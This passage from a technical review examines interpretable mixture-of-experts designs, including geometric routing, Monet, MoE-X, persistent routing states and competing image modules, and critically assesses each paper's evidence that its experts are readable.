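*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, by the same two researchers, describes a model with much smaller experts. Its routers compress the hidden state to 64 numbers and compare the result with a learned point, or centroid, for each of 1,024 experts per layer. Each expert has a single neuron:

$$E_i(h) = u_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(w_i \cdot h).$$

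SiLU is a smooth function that is close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input for large positive ones. The expert adds a multiple of $u_i$ that depends on how strongly the hidden state points along $w_i$. Since the output always lies along $u_i$, researchers can use the logit lens to find the words the expert promotes without running the model on any text. One expert in the last layer promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier".

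Each of these experts is built to have a single output direction. The paper therefore calls them monosemantic by construction, but a single direction can promote unrelated words. The researchers examined all 8,192 experts by hand and found that about 15% clearly promoted one category of word, while 65% were moderately polysemantic. Another 12% mostly absorbed very frequent tokens and fragments left over from tokenization.

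The researchers also intervened on the experts. For the prompt "The patient was diagnosed with a serious", they found the highest-weighted expert in each layer and zeroed these experts one at a time. One of these knockouts cut the probability of "brain" from 15.6% to 3.9%, the largest effect of any they report. This knockout doesn't test a label, because the researchers chose the expert by its weight and not by the words it promotes.

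A second experiment started from labels. For each of four categories, the researchers stopped the router from selecting the expert they had labelled with that category. The probability of words about time fell by 33.7% and that of place names by 23.2%. The probability of numbers and of connectives such as "moreover" barely changed, because the router rarely chose those experts on the test prompts.

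Blocking a randomly chosen expert had no effect in any category, but this was a very weak control. At most 12 of the 1,024 experts in a layer run for a token, so a random expert would be idle about 99% of the time. Blocking a different expert that was running would be a fairer control.

Steering worked more reliably. When the researchers shifted a token's position in the 64-number space towards the centroid of a time expert, the probability of words about time rose by a median of 321% over 44 prompts, including some unrelated to time, such as "The recipe calls for". Across ten categories, the increases ranged from 3% to 453%.

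Steering also works with a linear router, and what people can read in this design is mainly the expert rather than the gate. The paper still calls geometric routing more transparent because a reader can see an expert's function from its centroid, but a centroid is a list of 64 numbers in a learned space, with no words attached. For six of the ten categories, the researchers found the expert by decoding output vectors, which would work equally well with a linear router.

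### Five layouts of equal quality

In a companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts*, Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026) compared five ways of routing tokens through such experts, training each three times on Wikipedia text.

| Layout | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| 12 experts chosen at once | 34.22 |
| 12 at once, with a learned multiplier on their output | 34.10 |
| Three rounds of four experts | 34.65 |
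| Three rounds, each with its own compression of the hidden state | 34.05 |
| One to four rounds, depending on the layer | 34.60 |

They tested whether the differences between layouts were reliably smaller than a chosen limit of about one point of perplexity, and all ten pairs passed. The layouts still differ slightly, since the gap between the best and worst averages (0.60) is five times the typical variation between repeated runs (0.12). Even unlearned routing did fairly well, with a perplexity of 35.03 for frozen random centroids and 36.04 for a fixed assignment that ignores the text's meaning.

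The choice of layout hardly matters because each layout had its own training run, in which the experts adapted to the way tokens reached them. Removing one expert after training can still ruin the prediction of a word, because the finished model can no longer adapt. One model might learn to predict "brain" with expert 420 and another with expert 17. Both would predict it equally well, but each would predict it less well without its own expert.

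Ternovtsii and Bilak offer some evidence for this by comparing models trained from different random starting points. For each expert in one model, they looked for the closest match in the other. The weights matched no better than random vectors would, but the matched experts shared about five of the top twenty words they promote.

They describe this overlap as about 500 times the random level, but that level is the overlap expected for a single random pair of experts. The best match among 1,024 random pairs would usually share one word, so the overlap is closer to five times what chance would produce. Separately trained models therefore seem to develop partly similar experts.

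They also suggest that the layouts perform alike because successive rounds mostly repeat one another. In the three-round layout, the first two updates point in similar directions (cosine similarity 0.81), and a single round with a learned multiplier does just as well. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because when each round had its own compression, the similarity fell to 0.05 and the perplexity hardly changed.

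The readable parts of the design make performance worse. A linear router with the same experts scored 32.76, compared with 33.93 for the best run among the table's layouts (lower is better). Widening the compressed space from 64 to 341 numbers closed about two thirds of that gap. An ordinary dense network with the same total number of parameters scored 29.36, but it used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation per token. These models have only about 80 million parameters, so the gaps may be different at larger scales.

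### A state that only the routers read

The routing history of a token is hard to reconstruct because earlier choices influence later ones through the hidden state, which also carries everything else. Javat and Kazakov (2026), in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, gave the routers a separate channel. Each token has an additional state $s$ of 128 numbers, which the routers read and the experts don't. The router in layer $\ell$ computes its scores from both sources:

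$$r_\ell = W_\ell h_\ell + V_\ell s_\ell.$$

The state starts at zero. After each layer, a small learned component adds an update, or write, and the model keeps every number in the state between −5 and 5. If $\Delta s_\ell$ is the change that layer $\ell$ actually made, the state at a later layer $L$ is the sum of all the earlier changes. The lead that the state gives expert $a$ over expert $b$ therefore divides exactly among the earlier layers:

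$$(v_a - v_b)\cdot s_L = \sum_{\ell < L} (v_a - v_b)\cdot \Delta s_\ell,$$

where $v_a$ and $v_b$ are the experts' rows in $V_L$. Javat and Kazakov call this breakdown a routing ledger. Suppose the state puts expert A ahead of expert B by 1.2. The ledger might show that layer 2 contributed 0.9, layer 5 contributed −0.3 and layer 9 contributed 0.6.

They built the design into two small language models, each with 16 experts per layer and two running per token, and trained each model three times. To test whether the routers rely on the state, they deleted the term $V_\ell s_\ell$ from one router's scores. This changed the selected pair of experts in 87.6% of decisions in one model and 69.9% in the other.

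In this suppression test, Javat and Kazakov held the hidden state and the routing state fixed and did not rerun the later layers. The percentages therefore show how much a router's immediate choice depends on the routing state, but not how the changed choice would affect the answer. They also don't show that the model needs the routing state to route well, and models trained without it had almost the same perplexity.

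In another test, they removed a single write and let the rest of the model run normally, to check whether the writes with the largest ledger entries also had the largest effect when removed. The rank correlation was 0.82 in the model based on Gemma but only 0.37 in the one based on SmolLM2. A measure that also used derivatives reached 0.89 and 0.77, respectively. The ledger records exactly what each write added to the score, but it leaves out both the decision's sensitivity to that write and any influence through the hidden state.

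The state adds less than 1% to the computation. On four benchmarks, the Gemma-based model scored an average of 0.16 points lower than the version without the state, but results varied enough between runs that the true loss could be more than a point.

Javat and Kazakov acknowledge that methods applied after training can recover similar influences in ordinary models, and that the numbers in the state have no assigned meaning. The ledger can show that layer 2 favoured expert A, but not what in the text caused this.

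### Hundreds of thousands of experts

If experts are polysemantic because there are too few of them, an obvious remedy is to add more. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, built language models with 262,144 experts per layer, about 290 times as many as Kimi K3. Storing that many separate networks would take far too much memory, so they assemble each expert from two halves. In one version, a layer has 512 input halves $U_i$ and 512 output halves $V_j$, and any input half can combine with any output half (leaving out constants):

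$$E_{ij}(h) = V_j\,\sigma(U_i h), \qquad g_{ij} = g_i\,g'_j.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function. If an input half has a gate weight of 0.6 and an output half has a gate weight of 0.5, the expert made from them has a weight of 0.3. With 512 halves of each kind, there are 512 × 512 possible experts.

These experts are not independent. All 512 experts that share an input half respond to the same patterns. The router also selects halves, not pairs. If it wants input half 3 with output half 7, and input half 5 with output half 9, it also activates 3 with 9 and 5 with 7. (Several sets of gates work in parallel, which makes this less restrictive.)

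Park and colleagues list tokens for individual experts. One expert responds to the names of US states, including fragments such as "owa" from "Iowa". They also present two experts for "Bay" as evidence that experts respond to meaning and not just to spelling. One is for place names such as "Bay Area" and the other is for "Bayesian". The list for the place-name expert is less clear than its label suggests, because the token in seven of the ten examples is "Water", as in "San Diego County Water Authority".

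Their removal tests are more convincing. They assigned an expert to a subject if its routing probability was at least twice as high for that subject as for any other, then deleted all the experts for one subject at a time. Accuracy on questions about that subject fell by 2.7 points on average, and by up to 5.5, while accuracy on other subjects usually changed by less than a point. A fall of 5.5 points is substantial because a model of this size scores about 35% on these questions, only 10 points above guessing.

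The effect was larger in a version trained on computer code. Deleting its Python experts lowered the share of Python problems it solved within 100 attempts by 30.6 percentage points, but lowered the share for five other languages by an average of only 1.1 points, so general damage to the model can't explain the fall. Each deletion removed a large group of experts, though. In the test on subjects, a group contained about 2.2% of all experts, or nearly 5,800 per layer. The tests therefore support labels for whole groups, while the evidence for labels on single experts, such as the one for US states, comes only from examples.

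The main objection to such designs is that they need too many experts to be efficient. According to *RouterInterp*, an expert in an ordinary model covers several unrelated fine-grained features, so giving each feature its own expert would require an enormous number of experts. Monet solves the memory problem by building its experts from shared halves, but selecting different halves for every token would be slow on current hardware. Its layers therefore compute all the halves for every token and set the gate weights of unselected ones to zero. This loses the saving in computation that led engineers to adopt mixtures of experts.

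Park and colleagues compared two versions of Monet with dense models of similar size. The better version scored slightly lower than the dense models on average over eight benchmarks (47.8% against 48.4% for the middle size). OLMoE, an ordinary mixture of experts that uses a similar number of parameters per token, scored 50.2% after the same amount of training text. But OLMoE has about five times as many parameters in total, and another team trained it with a different recipe, so this comparison only roughly indicates how much performance Monet loses.

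*Interpretable by Construction*, an essay by a developer who builds on Monet, leaves open how much the design reduces training efficiency. The developer also admits that readability is still a goal, because knowing when an expert is active isn't the same as knowing what it computes. A comment on the essay adds that training can store meanings in combinations of experts. For example, one expert alone might stand for "dog", another alone for "cat", and both together for "bird", so short labels for each expert would leave out "bird".

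*Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes MoE-X, a design that aims to make neurons readable instead of experts. Each layer adds up its experts' outputs, so it is equivalent to one very wide feed-forward network in which most neurons are inactive for any given token. MoE-X adds two further sources of sparsity. Its experts use ReLU, which turns negative values into exact zeros, and its router favours experts in which few neurons are likely to be active. *The Expert Strikes Back* later found that sparser routing is associated with cleaner neurons.

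Yang and colleagues tested MoE-X on chess and language. They report that it predicts text better than GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and that its neurons are more interpretable than sparse-autoencoder features. The neurons may well be easier to read, but the router's choices are not. The router sends a token to an expert partly because few of that expert's neurons are likely to respond, so its choice doesn't directly show what the token is about.

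### Modules that compete for images

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, divided a layer of a small image classifier into four modules, with no separate router to choose between them. For each image, the network keeps only the module with the strongest response active and sets the others to zero. It has to compute every module to find the strongest, so this saves little computation.

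Let $q(x)$ be the softmax of the modules' response strengths for image $x$, and $H$ the entropy. Training adds the following term to the usual classification error:

$$L_{\text{route}} = \operatorname{average}_x H\bigl(q(x)\bigr) - H\bigl(\operatorname{average}_x q(x)\bigr).$$

The first part is small when the gate clearly favours one module for each image. The second part rewards the network for using all modules equally often over many images. The term does not use the image's category, so any match between modules and kinds of image has to develop during training.

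Such a match developed on a set of 100 photograph categories. Categories from the same broad group, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. Rossigneux and Haroun measured the mutual information between category and module, which can be at most 1.39 with four modules. It was 0.65 in their network, compared with 0.04 in an ordinary network cut into four arbitrary blocks and 0.05 in a network trained to form clusters of closely connected neurons. Their network's accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 58.8% for the ordinary network.

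The ordinary network is an easy baseline to beat because nothing in its training encouraged its blocks to differ. A network with a conventional learned router is a fairer comparison. With four modules, it did nearly as well as the competitive design, reaching 57.6% accuracy and mutual information of 0.50. The competitive design had a clear advantage only with more modules. With 16, its accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 51.0% for the learned router.

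Rossigneux and Haroun then removed one module at a time and compared the drop in accuracy on the categories that mostly used that module with the drop on all other categories. A larger gap means that the module matters more specifically for those categories.

| Network | Gap in the second hidden layer | Gap in the third hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
| Competing modules | 11.0 points | 18.2 points |
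| Clustered neurons | 21.9 points | 13.9 points |
| Ordinary network, arbitrary blocks | 10.6 points | 6.8 points |

In the third layer, the competing modules are clearly the most specialised. In the second layer, they are hardly more specialised than arbitrary blocks, although their mutual information with the categories is many times higher. The clustered network has the largest gap in that layer, but one of its modules serves 69 of the 100 categories. All these figures come from a single random starting point.

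Removing a competing module in the second layer also lowered accuracy on other categories by 11.4 points. Only one module is active per image, so many images from those categories must have used the removed module too, unless the modules share neurons. The label "dogs" could therefore describe a module's tendency across many photographs without letting us predict which module a particular photograph of a dog will use.

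### Examples and interventions

The designs differ a good deal in how their developers checked that they were readable.

| Design | Evidence from examples or scores | Evidence from interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Anchors | One traced sentence, ratings of experts | None |
| Geometric routing | Words that each expert promotes | Steering raised the intended words in all ten categories; blocking an expert lowered them for time and place, but hardly for numbers and connectives |
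| Persistent routing state | An exact ledger of writes | Ledger entries predicted effects well in one model and weakly in the other |
| Monet | Token lists for single experts | Removing groups of experts mainly affected the intended subject or language |
| MoE-X | Interpretability scores on chess and language | None among the headline results |
| Competing modules | Match between modules and image categories | Removal had a clearly specific effect in one of two layers |

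In Interpretable Mixture of Experts, a linear expert's coefficients fully describe its calculation, so a reader can use them to predict exactly how the output will change when any input changes, as long as the gate keeps choosing the same expert.

Most of the interventions in the table test what an expert or module does once selected, not why a gate selected it. *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* includes one small test that varied the input by placing the word "bank" in a phrase about a river and in another about finance. At the first selection, only 14% of the experts used for either phrase were used for both. The context clearly changed the route, but the phrases differ in several words as well as in the meaning of "bank", so any of these differences could have caused the change.
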